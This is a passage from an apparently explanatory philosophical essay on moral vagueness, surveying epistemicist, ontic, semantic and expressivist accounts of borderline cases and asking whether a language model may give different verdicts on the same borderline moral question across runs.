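The model should always forbid the recommendation, even though it rates the recommendation as probably permissible. Permitting it in 70% of runs is better than always permitting it, but only because the model forbids it in the other runs.

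No other mixture does better. If the model permits in a share q of runs, its expected cost is

1.2q + 0.7(1 − q) = 0.7 + 0.5q.

This is a straight line, so its lowest point is at one end, here q = 0. Different losses or a different confidence would change the slope and might move the lowest point to q = 1, but a mixture can at best tie with the two ends, which happens when the line is flat. With a confidence of 0.8, for example, always permitting and always forbidding both have an expected loss of 0.8, and so does every mixture of the two.

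In general, if p is the confidence that the act is permissible, a the cost of wrongly permitting it and b the cost of wrongly forbidding it, permitting is the cheaper policy when

p > a / (a + b).

If wrongly permitting is four times as bad as wrongly refusing, the model should permit only when its confidence that the upgrade is permissible is above 0.8. If that confidence falls steadily as the upgrade gets more expensive, there is a sharp cutoff price at which the model should switch from permitting to refusing. The model can find this cutoff because it depends only on the model's confidence and how bad each error is, but it may be far from the moral cutoff.

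Mixing verdicts could still be reasonable if the same case came up many times and the worst outcome mattered more than the average. Over 100 identical customers, always forbidding leads to a loss of 100 if that verdict is wrong and 0 if it is right. Permitting for exactly 20 of them leads to a loss of 80 either way. This raises the expected loss from 70 to 80 but lowers the worst possible loss from 100 to 80. However, someone has to plan this hedge, and the 20% share depends on the sizes of the possible losses, not on the model's confidence. A model whose answers happen to come out "permissible" 70% of the time has an expected loss of 105 and a worst case of 280, so it does worse than always forbidding on both measures.

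### Whether we may average over moral uncertainty

The calculation treats doubt about what is permissible like doubt about the weather, and Williams isn't sure this is legitimate. He distinguishes factual uncertainty from normative uncertainty. If you don't know whether pressing a button will give everyone a headache or put good food on the table, you are uncertain about a fact, and you should weigh the possible outcomes by how likely they are. If you know that pressing it will put Alpha into a virtual-reality simulation of her perfect life, but you don't know how good that would be for her, you are uncertain about value. Williams thinks doubts of this second kind should not affect what you ought to do, although other philosophers disagree.

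He uses a small example to show why it matters whether uncertainty is factual or normative. An outcome is worth 1 if a certain vague description applies to it and 0 if not. It is a borderline case, and you are 50% confident that the description applies. You could instead choose something worth 0.8. If your uncertainty is factual, the borderline outcome has an expected value of 0.5, and you should take the 0.8. If it is normative, the borderline outcome is worth either 1 or 0 and you can't know which, so you can't know which option you ought to choose.

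For the upgrade, the figures of 0.7 and 1.2 would no longer apply. Forbidding would bring a loss of either 1 or 0, permitting would bring a loss of either 0 or 4, and the model ought to give the true verdict. Mixing would still not be the best policy, since one of the two fixed answers brings no loss, but we could no longer calculate which one to give.

Williams is inclined to call the uncertainty in borderline cases factual, though he knows of no compelling argument on either side. He considers a man who may have promised, at a party, to vote for Mary. The man remembers exactly what he said, but his words were ambiguous and he was fairly drunk, so it is a borderline case of promising. He knows that one must keep one's promises and is unsure only whether that rule applies.

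Amputations is harder to classify that way. The surgeon doesn't have a rule containing a vague word like "promise" and a doubtful case to apply it to. What she lacks is the number of lives that outweigh an arm, and that looks like a question about value. If it is, and if Williams is right about normative uncertainty, expected costs can't tell her what to do. (Another objection is that hard choices tend to survive small improvements to one of the options, as in Flanigan and Halstead (2018), *The Small Improvement Argument, Epistemicism, and Incomparability*, whereas a tie in expected value would not.)

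### When usage shifts and "permissible" does not

Williamson's explanation of our ignorance requires that a slight change in how people use "permissible" would change what the word refers to. This is plausible for most vague words. If another community applied "bald" to men with somewhat more hair, we would say that their word had a slightly different meaning. Williams argues that "permissible" is different, relying on a thought experiment by the philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons.

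Moral Twin Earth is an imaginary planet very like ours, whose people also use a word "permissible" to guide their actions and to praise and blame one another. Suppose that on Earth some property to do with an act's consequences regulates the use of the word. On Twin Earth, what regulates it is whether the act accords with Kant's categorical imperative, which tells people to act only on principles that they could will everyone to follow. If a visitor from Earth heard the Twin Earthers deny that one may ever take a man's arm to save others, she would probably think that they were wrong about amputation, rather than that they were talking about something else. If so, the word refers to the same property on both planets, despite a very large difference in usage.

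Horgan and Timmons aimed the example at a different view, which *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* describes as the claim that moral facts are objective natural facts, combined with the theory that moral words refer to whatever property causes our use of them in the right way. But the example is just as awkward for Williamson. If "permissible" would have kept its reference under slightly different usage, then someone who says truly that 1,004 lives are enough could not easily have said the same words falsely, or at least not for the reason Williamson gives.

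A defender could reply that the word might be stable under large changes but unstable under tiny ones. Williams compares this to a stone loose in a hollow, which can shift by millimetres but not metres. He doesn't think the reply helps, because the intuition seems just as strong when two communities differ only over borderline cases. For example, if one language model permits the amputation from 900 lives upwards and another only from 1,100, we would naturally say that they disagree about amputation, and it would be strange to say that each is right in its own sense of "permissible".

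This objection removes Williamson's explanation of why we can't find the cutoff, but it doesn't remove the cutoff. In *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism*, John Hawthorne (2022) works out what would follow if "permissible" were stable. He uses a comparison from Dougherty's *Vague Value* (2013). "Orangutan" refers to a natural kind of animal, and it would still refer to that kind if people used the word a little more loosely. Perhaps permissibility is also a special property, and "permissible" would still refer to it if our usage were slightly different. In that case we can't find the cutoff because our powers of discrimination aren't good enough, just as we can't see the length of a rod to the nearest nanometre. Hawthorne points out that, by Williamson's standards, this would be plain ignorance, and "permissible" would not be vague.

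If "permissible" isn't vague, flipping is even harder to defend than it is under epistemicism. The cases that seem borderline would just be too hard for us to judge, and a model that gave two different verdicts on one of them would have to be wrong at least once.

Williams thinks a more promising basis for ordinary uncertainty is a theory that he and the philosophers Elizabeth Barnes and Ross Cameron developed, on which the world itself can be unsettled. In Barnes and Cameron's version, we should be uncertain about unsettled matters in the same way that we are uncertain about whether floods will stop tomorrow's trains. Someone who accepted this could keep the expected-cost calculation without accepting Williamson's claims about usage.

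### Could enough data about usage reveal the answer?

Schoenfield objects that epistemicism would let linguists settle moral questions. She imagines Cheryl and her partner agonising over whether an abortion at 150 days would be permissible. A linguistic anthropologist brings them survey data on how their community uses the word "permissible". The couple, who are expert philosophers of language, work through the data and conclude, with relief, that the abortion is permissible. Schoenfield thinks it absurd that anyone could resolve a moral doubt this way, and she concludes that the vagueness must lie in the moral world itself.

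Hawthorne replies that epistemicists don't think the folders would settle it either. Meaning depends on usage, but it doesn't follow that we could work out the meaning from the usage. He quotes Williamson: "Truth conditions cannot be reduced to statistics for assent and dissent." He adds that even if Cheryl could work out from the data which property "permissible" refers to, she would still have to find out whether this abortion has it.

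Language models learn from an enormous record of how people use words like "permissible". If Williamson is right, we have no grounds for thinking that a model has learned the moral cutoff from this record, or that the point where its verdict rate passes 50% is a good estimate of it. The 50% point may well reflect what people in the training text tend to say, but there is no known way to infer the moral cutoff from that.

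Williamson allows that creatures with far greater cognitive powers than ours might know the answer in cases that are borderline for us. Hawthorne adds that we could then learn it from them, if they had impressed us enough on questions we can check. But the being Hawthorne imagines knows the physical state of the world in full detail and exactly how reference depends on it. A model that can prove theorems nobody else could prove does not necessarily have that knowledge.

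### Moral truths that nobody can know

Dougherty raises a different worry with the case of someone who has promised to be punctual and is running late. An epistemicist will say that there is an exact minimum number of cents this person must be willing to spend on a taxi, but it is hard to believe that anyone could ever know it. Dougherty suggests that moral facts must be able to guide action, and a fact that nobody can know seems unable to guide anyone. The philosopher Cristian Constantinescu argues similarly that a moral reason must be one that somebody could come to recognise.

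Hawthorne answers with the case of Darryl, the father in the park. Standard logic implies that Darryl's series has a last permissible second, just as it implies a cutoff in Amputations. No one can say which second it is, and Hawthorne adds that identifying the last permissible nanosecond would be even harder. So there is a moral truth that we can't know. The argument has no premise about usage or sharp meanings, and defenders of several rivals to epistemicism accept every step. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to give up an ordinary rule of inference, and Hawthorne complains that the critics don't say which one or what would replace it.

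Hawthorne also thinks that unknowable facts can matter in practice. Darryl can't know that looking away for 40 seconds is wrong, but he can think it fairly likely, worry about it and take precautions. The policy of forbidding the upgrade at a confidence of 0.7 is such a precaution. But Hawthorne thinks it a bit odd to deliberate at length about a case we know to be borderline, since we also know that we won't find the answer. By the same reasoning, giving a model more time to think may change its verdict on such a case, but won't turn the verdict into knowledge.

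### How bad is a mistake right next to the line?

Constantinescu also finds it unjust that a nanosecond could decide whether Darryl deserves praise or blame. Hawthorne agrees that our reactions to the two cases shouldn't differ much. When Darryl only just acts permissibly, his act is, for all he knows, wrong. When he only just acts impermissibly, he does wrong unknowingly, which is much less bad than doing it knowingly.

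Hawthorne then uses the sorites to study ethics. He considers a series of cases in which the physical facts change smoothly, and asks whether the value on some moral scale, such as how much blame is fitting, also changes smoothly or jumps at the cutoff. He asks the same about the value of the world as its last creature dies, and about a person's moral worth as their capacity for love fades.

Hawthorne gives a non-moral example. Someone who has always wanted a fantastic kitchen improves a dull one a little at a time over many years, until an extra bit of sparkle makes it fantastic. Hawthorne doubts that the owner ought to feel a sudden leap of pride at that moment. He is tempted to say the same about many moral boundaries, including the one between permissible and impermissible. If slightly different usage would have put the cutoff slightly elsewhere, nothing makes the actual cutoff much more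 important than its neighbours. He doesn't regard the matter as closed, and he thinks a jump would be more natural if "permissible" referred to one special property.

If he is right about smooth change, how serious each error is in the upgrade example must depend on the price. Suppose the highest permissible price is $20 a month. A model that permits a recommendation at $20.01 makes a minor mistake, but permitting it at $60 would be far worse. The argument against mixing still holds, because at any one price the expected loss is linear in the probability of permitting the recommendation, however serious the two errors are.

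Mistakes in the borderline region are minor near the real cutoff but can be serious far from it, and nobody knows where in the region the cutoff is. If the borderline cases in Amputations run from 500 lives to 50,000 and the cutoff is at 600, a model that forbids the operation at 40,000 is letting 40,000 people die when it would be permissible to save them.

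## If no fact settles a borderline case, is either answer allowed?

Indeterminists don't think there is a hidden cutoff for a model to miss. If the borderline cases in Amputations run from 500 lives to 50,000, then on their view nothing makes one number in that range the smallest that justifies taking the arm. Neither a model that forbids the operation at 40,000 lives nor one that permits it at 600 has overlooked a moral truth, because even a being that knew everything would find no answer in that range.

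If no fact settles a borderline case, no fact makes either answer right or wrong. It isn't obvious that anyone may act on an answer that nothing supports, and indeterminists disagree about whether they may. They also disagree about why no fact settles the case.

### Is the vagueness in the world?

Most philosophers attribute the vagueness of "bald" to language. Every scalp has a precise number of hairs, but nobody decided how few a man must have to count as bald, so the word doesn't pick out one precise property. Schoenfield argues that moral realists can't explain the vagueness of "permissible" in the same way. By realists she means people who think moral properties belong to the deep structure of the world, whatever anyone thinks or says about them.

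She takes her test for vagueness in the world ("ontic" vagueness) from Elizabeth Barnes. The test involves hypothetical people who know everything and speak a perfect language, one with all and only the words needed to describe fundamental reality. If they would still run into borderline cases of permissibility, the vagueness is in the world.

Schoenfield argues by elimination. She rejects epistemicism because, as we saw, "permissible" seems to keep its reference when usage changes slightly. To rule out a purely linguistic explanation, she imagines a community called Liberal, which is like ours except that its members readily call it "permissible" to look away from a child for 50 seconds in a case like Darryl's. We would call that impermissible. When a father in Liberal says that it is permissible for him to look away for 50 seconds, is he right?

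Suppose he is. Then a slight change in usage changes what "permissible" refers to, and Cheryl and her partner could settle their doubts about abortion by reading survey data. Schoenfield finds that as absurd here as she did in the case of epistemicism. (One could reply that if the abortion really is borderline, the surveys will only confirm that it is. But her complaint also covers cases that are merely hard, where the surveys would give an answer.)

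Suppose he is wrong, because "permissible" has the same reference in Liberal as it has here. Then something other than usage must keep the reference the same without making the word precise. One suggestion is that some properties are more natural than others and attract the reference of our words. If only one property attracts the reference of "permissible", the word is precise. If several attract it equally, usage may determine which one the word refers to, and then the reference shifts with usage after all. If usage can't determine this, the word would be vague even in a community that agreed about every case, and it's hard to see how speakers of the perfect language could do any better.

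Schoenfield also considers the philosopher Ralph Wedgwood's conceptual role semantics, a theory on which a moral word refers to whatever makes our practical reasoning with it correct. For example, someone who accepts that operating is better than not operating goes on to prefer operating, and "better" refers to the relation that makes this step correct. Communities that reason in the same way therefore refer to the same relation, even if they apply the word to slightly different cases. But Schoenfield argues that if it is unsettled which relation makes the step correct, it will be unsettled for speakers of the perfect language too, so the vagueness is in the world after all.

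She offers no independent defence of worldly vagueness, and says that readers who can't accept it may prefer to give up either realism or moral vagueness. Constantinescu argues in *Moral Vagueness* that realists can't accept it if they think moral properties are independent of our minds and can't be reduced to natural properties. If such properties were vague, he argues, they would be mind-dependent or reducible. Williams believes that the theory of unsettled reality he developed with Barnes avoids this argument.

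### Is it in our words?

Sud (2019), in *Moral Vagueness as Semantic Vagueness*, thinks Schoenfield rejected a linguistic explanation of moral vagueness too early. He also uses conceptual role semantics. On his version, "wrong" refers to whatever property makes it most rational to move from "that was wrong" to blaming the person who did it. Which acts people call wrong doesn't affect what the word refers to. If the members of Liberal blame people for what they call "wrong", as we do, their word refers to what ours refers to.

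To explain the vagueness, Sud supposes that there are many precise moral properties, wrong₁, wrong₂ and so on, each with its own cutoff. Taking a bystander's arm to save five people might be wrong₁ but not wrong₂. Sud finds it incredible that blaming people for wrong₁ acts should be determinately more rational than blaming them for wrong₂ acts, or the reverse. The two may be equally rational, or "blame" and "rational" may be too vague to decide between them. Either way, nothing settles which property "wrong" refers to. A change in usage wouldn't settle it either, since usage plays no part in fixing the reference.

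That leaves Schoenfield's claim that speakers of the perfect language would have the same problem. Sud replies that the perfect language needn't be one that anybody could speak. It could have a separate word for each precise property, and then no sentence in it would be vague. He also thinks her test wrongly classifies some cases as worldly vagueness. Suppose we invent the words "elecuark" and "quarton" and stipulate that one refers to being an electron and the other to being a quark, but never say which is which. It is then unsettled whether an electron is an elecuark, although nothing about electrons is vague.

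The drawback of this view is that it requires a very large number of moral properties, some of which differ only over whether one more life is enough. These properties must either be fundamental or follow from a fundamental moral theory that nobody has discovered yet. Sud concedes that neither option may seem attractive, but says that any realist who attributes moral vagueness to language has to choose one. Still, his more limited conclusion that the stability of moral words doesn't by itself show that the world is vague seems right.

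### Or in our attitudes?

Expressivists think that someone who calls an act wrong is expressing a practical attitude, such as disapproval, rather than describing a moral fact. Because they don't start from a moral world, they can't attribute moral vagueness to vagueness in that world. They also don't explain the meaning of "wrong" by what it refers to. Baima (2014), in *The Problem of Ethical Vagueness for Expressivism*, concluded that expressivists can't account for moral vagueness.

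Gamester (2025), in *Expressivism and Moral Vagueness*, avoids this problem by asking what it is to *think* that a moral question is unsettled. He answers that it is to think the non-moral facts don't warrant a verdict either way, given the correct moral principles. This fits the earlier point that more information can't settle a borderline case.

Gamester then proposes a test for when a question is settled. Reasonable people can improve their moral outlooks, each by their own standards, by becoming better informed, more coherent and so on. A verdict is stable if no further improvement would overturn it. A moral claim holds determinately if it is the only stable verdict that any of these people could reach. If they reach no stable verdict, or if some reach one and others reach its opposite, the question is indeterminate. Gamester admits that this test may classify too many moral disputes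 as indeterminate, and suggests that one could be stricter about who counts as reasonable.

MacFarlane's *Vagueness as Indecision* gives an expressivist theory of vague words in general. He imagines a new worker at an apple-sorting plant who can see exactly how big each apple is, but still has to learn from her supervisor which ones to call "large". On his view, she learns a plan for using the word, and vagueness is indecision about where to draw the line. Speakers have a lot of freedom in where they draw it. Someone looking at eleven apples can ask for "the large one" or for "the four large ones" without making a mistake.

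A surgeon can't draw the line for "permissible" wherever it suits them, as people who want an apple can. Gamester is more cautious about moral words. On his account, the facts in a borderline case warrant neither verdict. We may still be allowed to reach one, but that doesn't follow from his account.

### Sharpenings

Defenders of all three accounts can describe a borderline case using sharpenings. A sharpening makes "permissible" precise by fixing a cutoff, and it is admissible only if it gets the clear cases right. Suppose for simplicity that Amputations has four admissible sharpenings, with cutoffs at 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 50,000 lives. Taking the arm to save 100 people is impermissible on all four, so it is determinately impermissible. Taking it to save a million is determinately permissible. Taking it to save 1,000 is permissible on two and impermissible on the other two, so the case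 is borderline.

Sharpenings also provide a way to answer the sorites argument. Every sharpening has a cutoff, so the premise that one more life never makes a difference is false on all of them. The cutoff isn't the same number on every sharpening, so one can reject the premise without accepting any particular number as the cutoff.

Theorists disagree about whether the claim "this is permissible" is true at 1,000 lives. Gap theorists say that it is neither true nor false, and count a claim as true only if it holds on every sharpening. Derek Parfit suggested that some moral questions have no answer in this sense. Glut theorists, including Dominic Hyde and Graham Priest, say that the claim is both true and false, and count a claim as true if it holds on at least one sharpening. Degree theorists say that it is partly true, and can measure how true it is by the share of sharpenings on which it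 holds. Williams prefers to say that a claim is true if it holds on the one correct sharpening, but that nothing settles which sharpening that is.

| View | "Taking the arm is permissible" (1,000 lives) | "Taking the arm is impermissible" (1,000 lives) | How confident to be in each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gap | neither true nor false | neither true nor false | not at all |
| Glut | both true and false | both true and false | fully |
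| Degree | half true | half true | half |
| Williams | unsettled whether it is true | unsettled whether it is true | unsettled |

The last column follows Williams's account of what each theorist ought to believe. These theorists would assess a model that simply answers "permissible" very differently. For a gap theorist, that answer isn't true, and neither is "impermissible". For a glut theorist, both answers are true.

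Each of these views has a difficulty. Gap theorists avoid Williamson's contradiction only by denying that "it is true that the amputation is permissible" amounts to "the amputation is permissible". Glut theorists have to accept contradictions. Degree theorists need a way of weighing the sharpenings. With four sharpenings, the claim at 1,000 lives is half true, but if every whole number from 500 to 50,000 is an admissible cutoff, the claim holds on 501 of 49,501 sharpenings, or about 1%. It isn't clear what would make either way of counting correct.

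### When vagueness makes no difference to what to do

Williams points out that these theories sometimes remove the practical problem. He imagines a bower bird that values an outcome by the number of blue objects in it. The bird can peck to the right and create one blue object, or peck to the left and create two borderline blue ones. It seems unsettled which is better.

But suppose that what matters is how many objects it is *true* to call blue. Then pecking left adds nothing to the count for a gap theorist and two for a glut theorist, so there is a definite answer, although they disagree about what it is. A degree theorist can add up degrees of blueness. Two objects that are each blue to degree 0.6 count for 1.2, which is more than one fully blue object, while two that are each blue to degree 0.4 count for only 0.8.

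Someone could treat a moral rule in the same way, by reading "don't break promises" as "don't let it be true that you have broken a promise". Williams doubts that this will work when the problem is how to weigh two different values against each other. Amputations is such a case, and rewording the rule doesn't settle how many lost arms matter as much as a lost life.

### The spoon, the fork and the knife

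So there will be cases where someone knows all the facts, knows that they don't settle what is permissible, and still has to do something. Williams wants advice that such a person can follow. He considers two rules:

- *The permission rule*: you may do something only if it is true that it is permissible.
- *The prohibition rule*: you may do something unless it is true that it is impermissible.

The two rules agree in clear cases but give different results when all your options are borderline. A gap theorist must then reject every option under the permission rule but can choose any of them under the prohibition rule. For a glut theorist, the results are reversed. A rule that forbids every option is useless to someone who has to choose one, so Williams thinks the gap theorist should adopt the prohibition rule and the glut theorist the permission rule. Both can then say that either option is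 allowed.

He tests this result on a promise. You have promised to bring the bower bird something blue, and you can bring either a blue plastic spoon or a plastic fork somewhere between green and blue. Surely you should bring the spoon, but the gap theorist can't explain why. It isn't true that bringing the fork is impermissible, so she has to allow it along with the spoon. The glut theorist also has to allow both, because on his view bringing the fork is permissible (and also not permissible).

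If the two theorists swap rules, they both get the spoon case right but another case wrong. If the choice is between the borderline fork and a red knife, you should surely bring the fork, which may at least count as blue. But after the swap, both theorists forbid the fork as well as the knife.

| Theory and rule | Blue spoon | Borderline fork | Red knife |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gap, prohibition rule | allowed | allowed | forbidden |
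| Glut, permission rule | allowed | allowed | forbidden |
| Gap, permission rule | allowed | forbidden | forbidden |
| Glut, prohibition rule | allowed | forbidden | forbidden |

Each rule sorts options into only two groups, which is too few for the example, where the fork is worse than the spoon and better than the knife.

Degree theorists can easily explain this ranking. It is fully true that bringing the spoon is permissible, partly true of the fork and not true at all of the knife. If you should choose the option that is most truly permissible, you should take the spoon over the fork and the fork over the knife. Williams thinks this is the best of the three theories, though he notes that a similar rule fails for ordinary uncertainty. A doctor might have one drug that is certain to help a little and two others, one that cures and one that kills, but not know which of the two is which.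 She should prescribe the first drug even though she knows it isn't the best.

The degree theorist's rule also leaves very little choice. Suppose the surgeon in Amputations is required to operate as soon as she is permitted to. Then exactly one of operating and refusing is permissible on each sharpening. She should operate if operating is permissible on more than half of the sharpenings, and refuse if it is permissible on fewer than half. She has a choice only if there is an exact tie. A degree theorist who wanted to allow either answer across the whole borderline region would have to allow any option that is permissible enough, an alternative Williams mentions but doesn't develop.

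### Why nobody neutral can object

Williams's own rule is that a choice is allowed if and only if it is not determinately impermissible, which means that at least one sharpening permits it. This rule allows the same choices as the gap theorist's prohibition rule, but Williams thinks he has a better reason for it.

Suppose the surgeon takes the man's arm to save 1,000 people, and a critic says she did wrong. The critic is claiming that the operation was impermissible, but no fact settles whether it was, and the critic has no better grounds for an answer than the surgeon had. Someone who stays neutral can say only that it is unsettled whether she did wrong, which isn't enough to condemn her. She could offer the same defence if she had refused to operate.

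A surgeon who was a gap theorist couldn't use this defence, because she would reject the claim that the operation was permissible. A surgeon who was a glut theorist would accept that claim, but she would also agree with the critic that the operation was impermissible. In both cases the critic could base the accusation on the surgeon's own view.

A more cautious rule would forbid whatever isn't determinately permissible. This would extend to vagueness what many people think about risk, that if it's wrong to bring something about, it is also wrong to risk it. Williams mentions the idea but doesn't pursue it. The rule would require you to bring the spoon. But it would also forbid both the fork and the knife, and it would leave the surgeon with nothing she may do if operating and refusing are both borderline.

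Williams's rule allows you to bring the fork even when you could bring the spoon, so he needs another explanation for why the spoon is better. To bring the fork as something blue, you have to make a judgement call that it *is* blue. Nothing supports that call over its opposite, so you could just as easily have made the opposite one. Even if you now think you kept your promise, you have to admit that you did so unreliably. Williams compares this to an unreliable coffee machine that sometimes makes great coffee. The unreliability is a fault in you, not in what you did. A good person avoids it where possible, and so brings the spoon. When the only alternative is the red knife, there is no reliable way to keep the promise, and an unreliable way is better than certainly breaking it.

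This gives the right answer in both cases but also limits how much the rule excuses. If you bring the fork, the bower bird would be taking sides by saying that you broke your promise, but it can still say that you should have brought the spoon. A neutral bystander could agree, since nobody disputes that the spoon was blue.

### One verdict on one case

The surgeon's freedom therefore depends on whether one of her options is clearly permissible, like the spoon. If she is never required to take the arm until well past the borderline region, refusing is clearly permissible throughout it. Williams's rule still permits her to operate there, but refusing is the reliable way to avoid doing wrong. If she is required to operate as soon as she is permitted to, refusing is just as borderline as operating, and she has no safe choice.

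Williams's *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values* gives a pair of cases that differ in this way. Alpha is about to step into a machine that will scramble her mind and body so thoroughly that nothing settles whether Omega, the person who steps out, is still Alpha. A broker offers Alpha a holiday now in return for hard labour by Omega later. If Omega is Alpha, then Alpha will do the labour for her own holiday, but otherwise she is making somebody else do it. She would clearly do nothing wrong by turning the deal down.

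In the other version Alpha gets the holiday whatever she says, and must choose whether Omega or a bystander called Beta does the labour. Omega would have to work twice as hard as Beta, for twice as long. If Omega is Alpha, she must choose Omega, since nobody else should have to labour for her holiday. If Omega is somebody else, she must choose Beta, who would suffer less. Neither choice is right in both cases, and Williams's rule allows either. He thinks she should still feel some anguish, because she could so easily have made the choice she now considers wrong.

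A model that has to answer "permissible" or "impermissible" about the amputation for 1,000 lives is in much the same position as Alpha in this second version. Strictly, Williams's rule is about actions, but he treats the judgement behind an action similarly. It is unsettled whether the judgement is accurate, and so unsettled whether one ought to have made it. A neutral critic therefore can't say that the model's verdict is false, whichever it gives. (Williams does ask for more than a random pick. The judge has to make up her mind, and that includes a resolution to decide similar cases the same way later.)

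This permission holds only for cases that really are borderline. It also doesn't cover a model that has the facts wrong, because Williams states his rule for people with no remaining factual uncertainty.

Outside an experiment, a model can usually give more than a one-word answer. In the middle of the borderline region, "this is a borderline case" is plainly true, while "permissible" and "impermissible" are not. If the person asking doesn't need a decision, calling the case borderline is better than giving a flat verdict.

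## May a model answer the same borderline case differently each time?

If amputating to save 1,000 people is a borderline case, Williams's rule allows a model to either permit or forbid it. It doesn't follow that one model may permit it on Monday and forbid it on Tuesday, because being allowed to do either of two things doesn't always mean being allowed to do both. Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, gives the example of someone who may date either of two people, but not both at once.

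Whether a model may answer the same borderline case differently each time depends partly on whether deciding a moral case commits you to deciding it the same way again. It also depends on whether separate runs of a model are one judge, who could break such a commitment, or many judges who never made one.

### Jack, Jill and Herbert

Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity*, imagines Jack sorting people into "bald" and "not bald" when he comes to Herbert, a borderline case. Jack would be comfortable tossing a coin. Once he knows that either choice is admissible, he has no further question about which to make. If Jill puts Herbert in the other pile, she and Jack don't really disagree, and Chang calls the difference "simply a clash of arbitrary decisions". The same would be true if two runs of a model sorted Herbert differently, so the inconsistency would not be a problem.

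"Morally better" seems different. Suppose Regina's case is in the middle of the series, and Jack has to say whether it would be morally better for her to keep her promise or to help the stranger. He would not be comfortable deciding by tossing a coin. If he did, he would still wonder whether the answer was right, and if Jill gave the opposite answer, they would have something to argue about.

Chang concludes that hard comparisons of value are not cases of vagueness. She thinks two options can be "on a par", meaning that they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good. If she is right, vagueness does not excuse a model that gives different answers to the same hard comparison.

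Williams replies that the features Chang describes also occur in cases of indeterminacy where no values conflict. In Alpha's anguished choice between Omega and Beta, for example, the unsettled question is who Omega is, not how to weigh one value against another. So Chang's contrast may not show that moral cases aren't vague, but it does mean we can't defend flipping on the amputation just by pointing out that flipping on Herbert is harmless.

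### Why the moral question stays open

Sud tries to explain the contrast. He thinks our rules for using a word like "bald" contradict one another along a sorites series, since one rule is that a single hair never makes a difference. We avoid the contradiction by not asking whether the men in the middle are bald. We lose very little by this, because we can instead ask how many hairs Herbert has, and the answer tells us everything we wanted to know about his scalp.

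Sud argues that we can't so easily drop the question of what we ought to do. He borrows the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's idea that we can't avoid choosing, since deciding to do nothing is also a choice. If Regina refuses to ask what she ought to do, she is in effect deciding to act on a whim. As a rational agent, she could do this only if she had concluded that it was permissible. But she doesn't know whether she ought to help the stranger, and if she ought to, acting on a whim isn't permissible.

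He also argues that no precise question can replace this one. If someone invented two precise terms, "ought₁" and "ought₂", and told Regina that she ought₁ to keep her promise and ought₂ to help, she would still have to decide what to do.

Sud presents these arguments as illustrations of an approach and admits that the first relies on controversial assumptions, including the assumption that judging what Regina ought to do involves judging what to do in her place.

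If Sud is right, a randomly drawn verdict is not much use to someone who has to act. Imagine that a surgeon asks a model about the amputation, gets "permissible", and then learns that half of her colleagues got "impermissible" from the same model. She is back where she started. (An indeterminist can accept all of this, because a question can stay open for us even if no fact answers it.)

### The case for alternating

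Williams has also developed a defence of giving different answers on different occasions. In this version of Alpha's story, she cares only about what happens to herself. A broker offers her an investment: if she pays $100 now, Omega will receive thousands of dollars. If she keeps the money, she can spend it on a party before she enters the machine. Williams assigns these values to the outcomes:

| | Omega is Alpha | Omega is someone else |
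| --- | --- | --- |
| Invest | +100 | −100 |
| Refuse | +10 | −90 |

If the machine gave Alpha an even chance of surviving, investing would have an expected value of 0 and refusing an expected value of −40, so she should invest. But in her case no fact settles which column is correct, and she has no probabilities to average them with.

Williams asks what we would see if we repeated the experiment many times, either with duplicates of Alpha or by wiping her memory after each choice. She might always invest or always refuse. She might switch from refusing to investing once Omega's payout was large enough. Or she might sometimes invest and sometimes refuse at the same payout. Researchers run a very similar experiment when they ask a language model the same question a hundred times in fresh conversations.

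Williams defends varying the choice by eliminating the alternatives. If Alpha always refused to invest, whatever the payout, she would be treating Omega like a stranger, as if it were settled that Omega is someone else. If she always invested, she would be treating it as settled that Omega is Alpha. A fixed switching point makes sense for people who believe in a hidden cutoff or in degrees of truth, but indeterminists who believe in neither are left with varying. Williams offers this argument only as a sketch and is wary of extending it from personal identity to every kind of indeterminacy.

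He then considers two rules for choosing. The first, which the philosopher Brian Weatherson calls Caprice, allows any option that is best on at least one sharpening. Under this rule, Alpha may vary her choice, but she may also invest every time. The second, Randomize, requires her to vary by choosing at random, giving each option a chance equal to the share of sharpenings on which it is best.

The four sharpenings of "permissible" from before have cutoffs at 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 50,000 lives. A model that followed Randomize would permit the amputation in half of its runs for 1,000 lives, in three quarters for 10,000 and in all of them for a billion. The share of runs that permit it would rise gradually with the number of lives, much like Borel's curve for "heap", and this variation would be correct rather than a sign of noise.

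The best thing about this proposal, I would say on Williams's behalf,

 is that it respects tolerance. Suppose every whole number from 500 to 50,000 is an admissible cutoff and all of them count equally. Then saving one more life raises the verdict rate by about 0.002 percentage points. A model with a fixed cutoff goes from never permitting the amputation to always permitting it, because of one life that nobody thinks could matter that much.

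One problem with the proposal is that, like a degree theory, it needs a correct way of weighing the sharpenings. Without one, there is no correct rate for a model to match.

Actual verdict rates also depend on factors unrelated to sharpenings. For example, lowering the temperature can raise a model's rate of permitting an amputation without changing the share of sharpenings that permit it, so the rates before and after can't both match that share.

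The rule that Williams suggests for degree theorists is to choose the option that is permissible to the highest degree. This rules out matching, even though degree theorists might seem likely to support matching. If operating is permissible to degree 0.7 and refusing to degree 0.3, a model that matched its rates to these degrees would choose the less permissible option in three runs out of ten. Stephen Schiffer, whose work on partial belief helped inspire Randomize, told Williams that his own account excludes this kind of inconstancy.

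### Why earlier choices bind later ones

Randomize also goes wrong if Alpha applies it afresh to every choice. Suppose she invests, and the broker then offers to return half of her money if she agrees to cancel Omega's payout. If Omega is someone else, she should accept, since she gets $50 back and loses nothing. If Omega is Alpha, she should refuse. So the second choice is as unsettled as the first.

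If she makes both choices at random with even odds, she has a one in four chance of investing and then cancelling. She will then have lost $50 and gained nothing, which is worse than refusing at the start, whoever Omega is. Each choice was allowed on its own, but no sharpening supports both.

Williams solves this by letting each choice rule out the sharpenings on which it was not best. When Alpha invests, she rules out the sharpening on which Omega is someone else, so she must turn down the second offer. If several sharpenings remain, she picks one of them at random.

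This makes memory very important. Williams imagines 99 borderline colour patches running from nearly red to nearly orange, with 100 equally weighted places to draw the line. Someone who sees only patch 91 will call it red 9% of the time, because only nine of the possible lines come after it. Someone who has already called the first 90 patches red has ruled out 90 lines. Nine of the remaining ten come after patch 91, so this person will call it red 90% of the time. Both are following the same rule. (Williams concedes that real people don't quite behave like this. Once they switch to "not red", they often go back and relabel the last few patches.)

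### Making up your mind

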